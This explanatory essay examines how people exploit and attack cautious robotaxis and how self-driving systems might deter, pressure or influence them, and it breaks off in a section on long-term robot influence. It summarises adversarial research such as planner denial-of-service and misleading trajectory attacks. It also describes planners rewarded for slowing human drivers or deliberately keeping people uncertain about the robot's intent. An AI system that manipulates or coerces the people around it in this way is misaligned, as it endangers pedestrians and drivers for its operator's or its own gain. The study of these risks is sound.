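A driver gains two cents by pushing in and loses eight to ten if punished later, so the threat works only if the driver has at least a 20 to 25% chance of meeting a car that has a record of them. On most roads, few drivers who cut in front of a particular robotaxi will meet it again.

*Carrot and stick* (Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues, 2018) treats a lane change as a game between strangers and lets them see each other's records. In a simulator, 39 people under time pressure accepted 67% of other drivers' requests to merge. When a display showed how cooperative drivers had been before, they accepted 86%, and 97% when the driver asking had a good record. Doing this on real roads would require cars that share such records.

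*How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* (Templeton, 2019) suggests that a fleet of self-driving cars keep its own record of the license plates, and even the faces, of people who repeatedly cut its cars off, and yield less readily to those people when it encounters them again. This would raise $q$ considerably in a city full of robotaxis. But tit-for-tat is much harder to analyze across a population than between two players, as Ezzat Elokda, a researcher at ETH Zurich, commented on Templeton's later post, *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* (2020). Elokda's group was instead studying a "karma" system, in which cars that give way now get priority later.

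*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models a large population of drivers rather than recognizing individuals. The drivers gradually shift toward whichever behavior has been working best for them. In one example, a human and a self-driving car share a narrow road with gravel beside it. If the self-driving cars always cooperate, the humans eventually stop cooperating, and the risk of a crash rises from 0.078% per encounter, when everybody cooperates, to 0.109%. Under the paper's policy, when the humans cooperate less, the cars do too. By the paper's figures, the cars would end up cooperating about 74% of the time, just little enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the humans, and the risk would be about 0.086%.

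The policy has been tried only in simulation, and it treats careful drivers badly. Even when every human driver cooperates, the cars push ahead in about a quarter of encounters. Always yielding was still the safest policy in two of the four kinds of encounter that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Cars can also try to deter people within a single encounter, which requires no memory. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a real vehicle and found that the sequential chicken model fitted pedestrians' behavior well. The cruise control in *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) estimates each driver's style from their recent movements. If a driver seems hesitant, it speeds up to close the gap before they can cut in. If they seem aggressive, it lets them in to avoid enraging them. In simulation, it improved safety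 by up to 79.8% over ordinary cruise control. But because it gives way only to aggressive drivers, it could teach people to drive aggressively.

### Bystanders, mistakes and the law

The bridge game had no other traffic. On a real street, a car that blocked the road for 18 seconds would also delay innocent drivers behind it. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two stopped Waymos before she called the police. Those cars weren't reported to be punishing anyone, but someone stuck behind a punishing car would have no driver to ask and just as little idea why it had stopped.

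The game also made it obvious who had the right of way. On a road, somebody may push in because they misjudged a gap or didn't see the car. Tit-for-tat punishes a mistake the same way as a deliberate offense, and if both sides use it, one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. More forgiving versions let some offenses pass but deter less. People can also misread the car. The drivers in Scarì and colleagues' study found an automated car aggressive or hard to read when it was only trying to merge, so they might mistake a punishment for more bad driving and learn nothing from it.

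Templeton's most radical proposal is that empty cars should, on very rare occasions, refuse to yield when they have the right of way and allow a minor collision. He concedes that laws requiring drivers to avoid accidents may forbid this. A commenter called the idea vigilante justice and argued that deliberately causing an avoidable crash is a crime in the United States. A human driver can claim that they couldn't stop in time, but a self-driving car's logs would show that it could. Cooper's car never hits anyone, which removes the worst of the liability, but its designers would still have to defend obstructing traffic on purpose.

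As a milder alternative, Templeton suggests that companies send recordings of the worst offenders to prosecutors. That would leave punishment to the courts, but it depends on private companies watching the public. Waymo has already reported some of its own riders to the police, and The Next Web (2026) describes the unease that followed. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sympathetic. He told Michigan Public (2026) that a company has good reason to protect its cars, much as a taxi driver keeps an eye on the back seat. Recording other drivers goes further, because they never chose to ride with the company.

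Official penalties may not work as intended either. *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars* (Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, 2019) reports an experiment in which 326 people repeatedly chose whether to drive fast, drive slowly or let the car drive itself. The possibility of a fixed fine did not reduce the fastest driving, but a fine that grew with other drivers' contributions did. The average speed stayed the same, apparently because, with fewer fast drivers on the road, some people who would have let the car drive itself felt safe enough to drive faster.

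## People who block robotaxis on purpose

The drivers and pedestrians described so far took advantage of cautious cars to save time, then left them alone. Since 2023, other people have stopped robotaxis to protest, to reach the passenger or to attack the car. A car that waits for people to finish crossing has no obvious way to deal with someone who is blocking it on purpose.

### Traffic cones on the hood

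In July 2023 an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars. MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes two masked people running into the street, placing a cone and leaving on e-bikes. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. Cars stopped this way usually did not move until somebody took the cone off.

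California regulators were about to vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could carry paying passengers in San Francisco around the clock. The group objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). It told its followers to check that a car was empty before stopping it. A reporter from Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, watched the group stop three cars in one evening. On its busiest night that week, it stopped about ten. Cruise had about 300 cars out at night and Waymo about 100, so the group stopped at most about one robotaxi in 40 that night. The activists also tried to put a cone on a Waymo whose dark windows hid a passenger, who swore at them.

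Neither company told MPR News why a cone disables a car. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. Waymo replied that this was a misunderstanding but gave no other explanation. The activists said company crews could reach a stopped car within ten minutes, which suggests remote staff couldn't get it moving by themselves.

The protest did not stop the expansion, which the state approved in August by three votes to one. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet. In The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, Waymo calls the practice vandalism and promises to report it to the police.

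### Passengers in blocked cars

In late September 2024, a woman who gave her name as Amina V. was riding in a Waymo on Mission Street. At a red light, a man stood in front of the car, left, and came back with a second man. They demanded her phone number and ignored her when she asked them to move. She told KQED that the encounter lasted a few minutes, during which the car's screen showed a message that help would come shortly. The car stayed still after the men left. She pressed the support button, and the staff, who had seen the men through the car's cameras, asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police. The car then drove on, though it is unclear whether it restarted by itself or the staff prompted it. Waymo gave her a free ride but did not announce any change to how its cars respond.

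The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* describes other cases from that fall. One man tried to get into a Waymo at a red light and briefly showed what looked like a knife. It was over before the passenger could call anyone. Another passenger, Stephanie, was riding home with her sister when a carload of young men followed them, honking and shouting. A human driver could have changed route to avoid leading the men to her home. Waymo's staff can change a car's destination or next stop but not its route, and she didn't know how to redirect the car herself. She called 911, but the dispatcher said they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle.

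In a more violent attack, reported in March 2026, a man hammered on the windows of a Waymo with a passenger named Fulop inside, and the car did not drive away. Fulop says in The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) that the man would eventually have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window. SFist (2026) reports that Fulop stopped taking Waymos at night. It also reports that five people on e-bikes surrounded another rider's car in Los Angeles.

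Two months later, on 9 May, two men stopped a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco's Marina District. Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. One of the men grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, remote staff declined Watson's request to move the car. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn.

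Waymo told KQED in 2024 that such cases were "exceedingly rare" and pointed to its 100,000 rides a week, but gave no count of incidents. At that volume, one case in every 100,000 rides would mean about 50 a year. News reports can't be used to estimate the rate, because incidents that somebody filmed are more likely to be covered. Incidents can also cluster. Futurism reported that vandals marked three driverless cars in the Mission District within a few hours on 21 September 2024, one of them with a man inside. The reports do show that the harm can be serious. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* found no case of a violent assault on a robotaxi passenger, but the attack on Watson came very close to one.

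### Why the car doesn't drive away

A rule that a car must not move toward a person in its path works well for ordinary pedestrians because they want to leave the road, so each of them delays the car by only a few seconds. But the rule has no time limit, so someone who wants the car to stay can keep it there for as long as they stand in front of it.

A human driver might behave just as cautiously toward a pedestrian, but an attacker can't count on it. The driver may reverse, mount the curb or accelerate. As in the game of chicken, even a small chance of being hit can deter people. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the human driver the "captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens on board. He told The Washington Post that a robotaxi passenger can't order the car to break traffic rules by driving at a person in self-defense.

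The car could instead try to recognize hostile people and treat them differently. The difficulty is that nearly everyone who stands in front of a car is harmless. They may be picking something up, directing traffic, drunk, or waving because a child is behind the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 is hostile, and that the software correctly flags 95% of hostile people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 people it would flag 95 who were hostile and 999 who were not. The chance that a flagged person is hostile is

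$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 0.09$$

How sure the car needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let $h$ be the probability that the person is hostile, let rescuing the passenger be worth 1, and let $k$ be the harm the action does if the person is harmless. The action is worthwhile when

$$h > k(1-h), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Pushing forward could injure somebody. If $k$ is 100, the car has to be 99% sure, so the software in the example would have to flag fewer than about one harmless person in 100,000. Backing away along an empty street only wastes time. If $k$ is 0.05, a probability of 5% is enough, and a single flag already gives 9%.

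Watching for longer would help, but repeated looks at one person aren't independent, because someone shouting in distress at the first look will probably still be shouting at the third. If the looks were independent, a second flag would raise $h$ from 9% to 90%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. An attacker beating on the windshield is easier to identify, but by then the passenger is already in danger.

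Even correctly judging that people are blocking a robotaxi on purpose wouldn't always justify driving forward. The two men who wanted Amina's phone number were plainly harassing her, but running them over would have been far out of proportion. If robotaxis instead backed away when people shouted, people who learned this could chase them down the street for fun.

### Help from staff, police and the law

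Robotaxis already have remote assistance, with mixed results. Staff reassured Amina but did not free her car while the men were there, and they refused to move Watson's. According to Gazetteer SF, remote operators can give a stuck car simple prompts, but Koopman understands from Waymo's account that they can't drive it. When prompts aren't enough, Waymo sends a human driver. If the driver takes ten minutes to arrive, as crews did during the cone protests, an attack like the one on Watson could already be over.

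Letting ordinary support staff drive would not necessarily be better, because Koopman thinks a call center worker would need longer to understand the situation than the passenger could safely wait. He suggests that a small team of trained crisis specialists might take full control in an emergency, but someone would have to accept responsibility if they injured a bystander. Nobody has reported a trial of the idea. A car that moved back by itself when the way was clear would act sooner, without needing a human to understand the situation, but it could do nothing if people surrounded it.

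Rerouting might have helped Stephanie, whose car was moving, but it can't help a car with a man in front of it. Companies can also keep cars out of risky areas in advance. UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard* covers the no-go zones that Waymo set up in San Francisco after people burned and vandalized its cars during protests. Such zones make sense for a planned event, when the risk is concentrated in a known place and time. Amina suggested that the cars also avoid certain neighborhoods altogether, but that would deny service to the people who live there because of what a few others had done.

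The evidence that warnings work is weaker. The flashing lights on the coned cars did not discourage the activists, and Cooper and colleagues did not test their car's horn separately from its punishments. A warning that the cameras are recording would at least be credible, because prosecutors have used such recordings. KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say* reports on a woman who faced 17 felony counts of vandalism. In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over several attacks, including one in which he allegedly caved in the windshield of an occupied Waymo.

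Police can end a long incident, as they did when a crowd climbed on three stalled Waymos in the Marina District at about two in the morning, according to Gizmodo. Most of the encounters with passengers were too short for police to intervene. Afterwards, passengers depend on the company, which owns both the damaged car and the recordings. Waymo refused to give Watson its footage. Barmann reports that the police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Waymo also refused to give footage to Stephanie, who hoped it showed the other car's license plate. The company says it answers lawful requests from investigators. Passengers would be better off if their own complaint were enough for police to request the footage.

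Laws against obstruction may fit these cases badly. When the cone protests began, the police had not said whether placing a cone was a crime. A reader of Mission Local listed three sections of California's vehicle code that might apply. Two concern tampering with a vehicle or damaging it, and the third concerns interfering with the driver's control, which is hard to apply to a car without a driver. Two men standing in a crosswalk have not touched the car. A clearer law would give police a reason to intervene, but it would deter only people who expect to be identified, and some activists wear masks to avoid that.

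### Planners that stop for roadside clutter

Wan, Shen and colleagues showed in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), published the year before the cone protests, that harmless objects could immobilize a self-driving car without touching it. They looked for what they call semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable without stealing anything or breaking in. Here the attacker may only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car driving legally. Blocking the road directly doesn't count, because then the car is right to stop.

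The testing program PlanFuzz starts from a simulated traffic scene and adds objects in places where, by normal driving conventions, they should make no difference. If the planner abandons its maneuver anyway, the program has found a flaw. Otherwise, the program measures how close the planner came to abandoning the maneuver, keeps the most promising scenes and varies them further. A standard random-testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours, while PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average from the same starting scenes.

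Wan and colleagues ran it on three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, with objects well outside the lane on both sides, the car stopped on a clear road and was still there half an hour later. The planner required so much clearance on each side of the car that a narrow road didn't have enough room. The researchers then recorded a similar scene with the sensors of a real car, which a person drove for safety, and the planner decided to stop in every frame.

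Of the nine flaws, one looked like a programming mistake, three came from safety margins that were too wide, and five came from misjudging what others intended. For example, a planner could mistake parked bicycles for traffic waiting at an intersection, or conclude that a car following behind was occupying the lane it needed to enter. A better model of intentions would therefore address more of these flaws than narrower margins would, though it might not have helped with the cones, which rest on the car itself. Wan told MPR News that overcautious programming was part of the reason driverless cars behave as they do, but he studied open-source software, not Waymo's or Cruise's.

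Wan and colleagues warn against simply shrinking the margins, since engineers may have chosen them to prevent collisions. They suggest margins that narrow as the car slows down, and software that recognizes suspicious arrangements of objects, but they tested neither. They also describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck near cones that were not blocking its way. The car asked remote staff for help twice, which made things worse, and the passenger waited more than ten minutes before a crew arrived.

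### Misleading a car by driving beside it

A driver can also exploit the software that predicts where other cars will go. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives near a self-driving car on a path that an algorithm has altered to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The altered path is one a real car could follow and stays within a meter of the original, so that it looks like normal driving.

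Researchers tested three models that predict other cars' movements, using 100 scenes from each of three collections of recorded traffic. On average, altering a car's path increased the distance between its predicted and actual positions by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the prediction was off by more than half a lane's width, enough to make the car appear to be changing lanes. Attackers did almost as well when they could only query the model without inspecting it.

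Misleading the software for longer was harder. On one of the collections, 53.6% of attacks caused errors of more than half a lane when the attacker had to mislead a single prediction, but 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every prediction over three seconds. A car that keeps replanning could recover from a single bad forecast, but three seconds of bad forecasts can be enough to create a danger. In one scene, the software predicted that the other car would cut in, though it kept going straight, and the planner called for braking at 12 meters per second squared, harder than most cars can brake. A driver following behind might not have stopped in time. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator.

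| Defense tested by Zhang and colleagues | Error under attack | Error in normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Training on randomly altered paths and smoothing all paths | 26% lower | 11% higher |
| Smoothing all paths, without retraining | 13% lower | 28% higher |
| Smoothing only the paths that a detector flags | 12% lower | 6% higher |

The detector looks for unusually uneven acceleration. It caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal driving. If one driver in 1,000 were an attacker, only about one flag in 300 would be correct. So many false alarms are tolerable here because each one only makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but they would make the detector useless for deciding whom to push toward. With the better training, the planner in the braking scene had to brake only half as hard.

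Later work improved both the attacks and the defenses. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) generated more realistic misleading paths, which raised prediction errors by more than 50% and in simulation could send a car off the road or into other vehicles. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained the prediction model on attacks as well as normal driving. This improved performance under attack by 46% and reduced it in normal conditions by only 3%, a much better tradeoff than earlier defenses offered.

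These percentages are hard to translate into safety. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) covers 17 papers and finds that most of them measure the average distance between predicted and actual positions, which is a poor measure of what an attack does to the car. A one-meter error toward the car's lane can trigger an emergency stop, while the same error away from the lane may do no harm. Cao, Xu and colleagues did connect their defended model to a planner, and found significantly fewer collisions and departures from the road.

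## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

People push in front of a robotaxi, or stand in its way, because they expect it to wait. One response is to make the robotaxi wait less, which Waymo did in 2025. That June, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting how the cars drive, took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride-along. According to SFist, he was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". For example, the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Most human drivers do this too, although it is technically against the rules.

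David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, confirmed that engineers had been testing more humanlike behavior to shorten trips. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, they had expected a trade-off between obeying traffic law and speed, but he told the Chronicle that "It wasn't that at all". Six months later, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for running a large service in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

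### What Waymo confirmed and what people noticed

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to block traffic either. Most people cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same by design. Ludwick would not discuss particular cases of rule-breaking.

Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. One San Francisco driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel and compared them to New York taxis. A frequent passenger found that Waymos passed other cars more closely than a person would. Another resident heard from a friend that a Waymo had rolled through a stop sign, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Any of these people may have noticed more because they had heard the cars were changing.

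Some of the behavior looks like error. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn beside a sign that prohibited it. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. There is no evidence that Waymo wanted its cars to make illegal U-turns.

The change also had no clear starting date. *Work in Progress* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reports that Waymo was already working on assertiveness that year, when its vans confused other drivers with half-hearted attempts to change lanes and sometimes missed highway exits. The cars also did not always yield before 2025. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarizes a test by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

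Waymo's public statements describe the new driving style but not how engineers produced it. The engineers may have given the planner a better model of how people react or set it to accept smaller gaps. Either change would look assertive to an observer, but only the first involves predicting people's intentions.

### Is an assertive car easier to live with?

Margines argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect a human driver to do. The hesitant vans of 2018 are evidence for this, as are the drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' experiment who misjudged the car that always yielded. But predictability depends on what people are used to, so an unannounced change in driving style makes a car less predictable until people adjust. A man named Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front, which took him "off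 guard" because he had expected the old behavior.

The claim about disruption is easier to accept. One passenger had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. A car that goes around such an obstacle also frees everyone waiting behind it.

More assertive driving should also give people less to gain from pushing in. In the Broaddus experiment, drivers without the right of way went first much less often against the car that copied human drivers than against the one that always yielded. No published data show whether San Francisco drivers have become less pushy around Waymos. The rolling start is unlikely to have contributed much to any such change, because the pedestrian has already made the car give way by the time it moves.

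Much of the burden of assertive driving falls on pedestrians, who have no vehicle to protect them. An older person who crosses slowly may feel hurried by a car that a commuter barely notices. Shorter trips benefit Waymo but not the pedestrians its cars frighten.

The argument about breaking the law depends on which law is broken. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck resolves a conflict between two rules, while a rolling start only saves time. Human drivers who break rules risk a ticket, but when Bindley wrote, California police could not cite a car without a driver. The state has since adopted rules that let them cite the company.

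A software release can change how thousands of cars drive, whereas an impatient human driver affects only one. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026. If a new setting startled one extra pedestrian every 10,000 miles, it would startle about 5,000 more people over those three months. The company can also correct a bad setting in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

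### Is the rolling start manipulation?

Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second has passed the front of the car but still has a 3.5-meter lane to cross. A car that sets off immediately saves 2.5 seconds. If it accelerates gently, it is moving at about 1 meter per second after the first second and can still stop within roughly 30 centimeters. A collision is unlikely even if the pedestrian turns back, so the usual harm is a brief fright. The harm could be worse for somebody who stumbles or who can't see that the car has started moving slowly.

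Of the four criteria Carroll and colleagues discuss, incentive is present but weak. The car saves a little time if the pedestrian speeds up, but most of the time it saves comes from leaving early. Intent is harder to establish, because a car whose path is already clear would presumably set off even if this didn't affect the pedestrian. Sadigh's highway planner, by contrast, changed lanes because doing so would slow the other driver. The maneuver isn't covert, since anyone can see the car move, though pedestrians can't see the policy behind it.

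This is more pressure than manipulation. It would be coercion if the car crept forward to hurry a pedestrian who was still in front of it. A video of the crossing might not show whether the car moved for that purpose, but an engineer could find out by checking whether the planner's reward depends on how fast the pedestrian walks.

### Injury crashes before and after

If assertive driving were dangerous, crash rates might rise. Waymo regularly publishes its total mileage and crash rates, so subtracting each total from the next gives the figures for the period between them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and The Verge reports 48 injuries over that distance. The later rows use the totals Waymo published for September 2025 and June 2026, with crash counts calculated from the rates.

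| Period | Miles without a driver | Crashes with a reported injury | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | 56.7 million | 48 | 0.85 |
| February to September 2025 | 70.5 million | 46 | 0.65 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 144.2 million | 89 | 0.62 |

The rate fell as the cars became more assertive, and over the whole record it is 82% below Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars injure few people, and there is no sign that the new style made them more dangerous. But the decline doesn't show that assertiveness made them safer, because the software also improved in other ways over those months, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between any two neighboring rows.

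In San Francisco, the rate was 0.88 up to September 2025 and about 0.48 over the next nine months. But Waymo's human benchmark for the area, which it adjusts to match where its cars drive, fell from 7.91 to 6.71 between the two reports. Some of the improvement may therefore also come from a shift to safer streets.

Rear-end crashes offer a slightly better test. If hesitant cars get hit from behind because they brake unexpectedly, assertive ones should be hit that way less often. Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 44 in the 127 million miles up to September 2025 and another 44 in the 144 million miles after that. This is a drop of 12% per mile, in the direction Margines would predict but far too small to rule out chance.

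The numbers for pedestrians are even smaller. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian up to June 2026, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. Three of the seven happened after September 2025. If the risk per mile had doubled at that point, there would still be about a 13% chance of three or fewer such crashes in the later period.

The rates also include only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. They therefore miss the incidents a rolling start is most likely to cause, such as a pedestrian jumping back or a cyclist swerving and falling without hitting the car. Counts of minor collisions might reveal more, but the federal reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), the same month the Chronicle described the new style. Companies previously had to report any property damage. Now they can leave out some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so counts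 from before and after that date can't be compared.

Independent reviews don't fill the gap. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* examined 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that involved an injury or an airbag, and judged only one to be clearly Waymo's fault. The review is a useful baseline, but it ends before anyone reported the change in driving style. State records are also incomplete. The Frisc found that Waymo's crash reports to the California DMV omitted a six-car pileup in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog.

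### Stopped school buses

The clearest case of illegal driving after the change involves school buses. Drivers must stay stopped while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a news report showed a Waymo failing to stay stopped for a bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

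Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December and blamed a software issue. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to the software release of 20 August 2025 and lists the release of 5 November as the fix. No car hit anyone while passing a bus, but the case shows how quickly a fault can spread through a fleet, since one update affected thousands of cars.

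More assertive driving may explain why a car stopped for a bus and then drove past it, but this is speculation. The faulty release came two months after the Chronicle's article, and a car that has learned to go around stopped delivery trucks might treat a stopped bus the same way. The car may instead have failed to recognize that the bus's signals were active.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 suggests that the problem was recognizing signals. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo stopped for a bus, sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and waited for the answer. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

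The fix may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 cars, because most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had finished updating them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But citations undercount violations, because somebody has to see the car and report it.

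### Close calls

Near misses would be better evidence about driving style than crashes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a 2026 CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. San Francisco residents described close calls between Waymo cars and pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs, and some said the cars had failed to yield.

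These reports show that crash figures miss some problems, but not whether assertive driving causes them. Complaints also rise when there are more cars on the road and when the news covers them. Some of the cars in CNN's cases froze during a power outage or blocked emergency crews, which suggests that they were too cautious or misunderstood the situation. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how often pedestrians have to get out of the way.

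None of these sources isolates the effect of assertiveness. Waymo could measure it by giving the new driving style to a random half of its cars in the same neighborhoods, then comparing how often pedestrians stepped back and other drivers braked hard. Its cars already carry the sensors needed to record both. Regulators have less data. A bill in Arizona would have required companies to report near misses, but it failed.

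### Letting the customer choose

Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires a person ready to take over, lets customers choose among several driving styles. In October 2025 the company introduced one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. Regulators had already objected to part of this approach, and in 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a feature that let them roll slowly through some stop signs.

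Waymo in effect chooses one value of Sun and colleagues' courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ for its whole fleet, while Tesla lets each customer adjust something similar. A customer who chooses Mad Max saves time, but the drivers the car cuts in front of have no say. The Tesla driver is still responsible for the car and can get a ticket, which gives them some reason for restraint. A Waymo passenger doesn't choose how assertively the car drives and doesn't get the ticket if it breaks the law, so the company has to answer for the setting and any violations.

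Selectable profiles also make the cars harder to predict. People who meet Waymos every day can learn how they behave, but nobody can tell from outside which profile a Tesla is using, so other drivers have to respond to the mix of profiles on the road. In the crosswalk game, even a few cars that refused to yield would make a pedestrian wait for all of them. The same could happen, less dangerously, with merging, where a few customers who choose an aggressive profile would discourage people from pushing in front of any Tesla, including those set to drive gently.

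## Drivers who stop responding to a robot's influence

People who meet the same kind of car every day learn how it drives, so a maneuver that makes them brake the first time may not work the twentieth. The 2016 merging planner can't account for this because it assumes that a driver always reacts to a given maneuver the same way. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested how well this influence lasts.

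### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

The researchers put a simulated self-driving car on a highway, at an intersection and in a roundabout. It planned as the leader in a leader-follower game, and its reward at each moment was

$$r_R = -v_H - 10\,[\text{collision}]$$

where $v_H$ is the human driver's speed and the bracket equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The car gained nothing from getting anywhere itself, only from slowing the human down. It assumed that the human liked speed and counted a collision as 100, ten times what it cost the car, so it could expect the human to be the one who avoided a crash.

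Each participant met the car 12 times in each setting and earned points for moving forward and avoiding collisions. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants first practiced without the car until they reached expert scores, so that getting better at the task would not be mistaken for resistance to the car's influence.

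The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, and the drivers got further along the road. Negative values in the table mean an increase over time.

| | Online: choosing to pass | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
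| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
| All settings | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |

The roundabout was an exception in the online study, because people rarely yielded there even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that these participants thought they had the right of way. But the people who actually drove changed their behavior in the roundabout too. Online participants chose between only two options, so their answers couldn't show whether they would still slow down but brake less than before.

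No participants met an ordinary car 36 times for comparison, so some of the change may come from familiarity with the game. The points also gave participants a reason to keep looking for a way around the car, which a distracted commuter may not do.

### Making the robot harder to predict

A robot car could keep its influence by punishing drivers who push past it, as in the bridge game. Sagheb and colleagues instead proposed three changes to the planner to keep people from anticipating the car's actions.

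The simplest way to vary the robot's behavior is to add random noise to its actions, within limits that make a crash unlikely. Another is to give the robot a larger reward the more a new encounter differs from the most similar earlier one. Human drivers vary their timing and steering like this without trying.

The last change makes people unsure what the robot is trying to do. The researchers split its reward into a task part, such as slowing the human down, and a coordination part, such as avoiding a collision. The human holds a belief $b$ about the coordination part and updates it after encounter $i$:

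$$b^{i+1} \propto b^i \exp(R_R)$$

Behavior that would earn a careful robot a high reward therefore makes the human more confident that the robot is careful. The robot then maximizes

$$\sum_t r_R + \lambda H(b^{i+1})$$

where $H$ is entropy. The planner that probed drivers' attention earned a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about the human, while this one earns a bonus for increasing the human's uncertainty about the robot.

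To illustrate the bonus's effect with invented numbers, suppose a drone keeps crossing a person's path. A careful drone backs off early in 90% of encounters and a careless one in 30%. The person is already 90% sure that this drone is careful.

| Belief that the drone is careful | If it backs off early | If it flies on |
|---|---|---|
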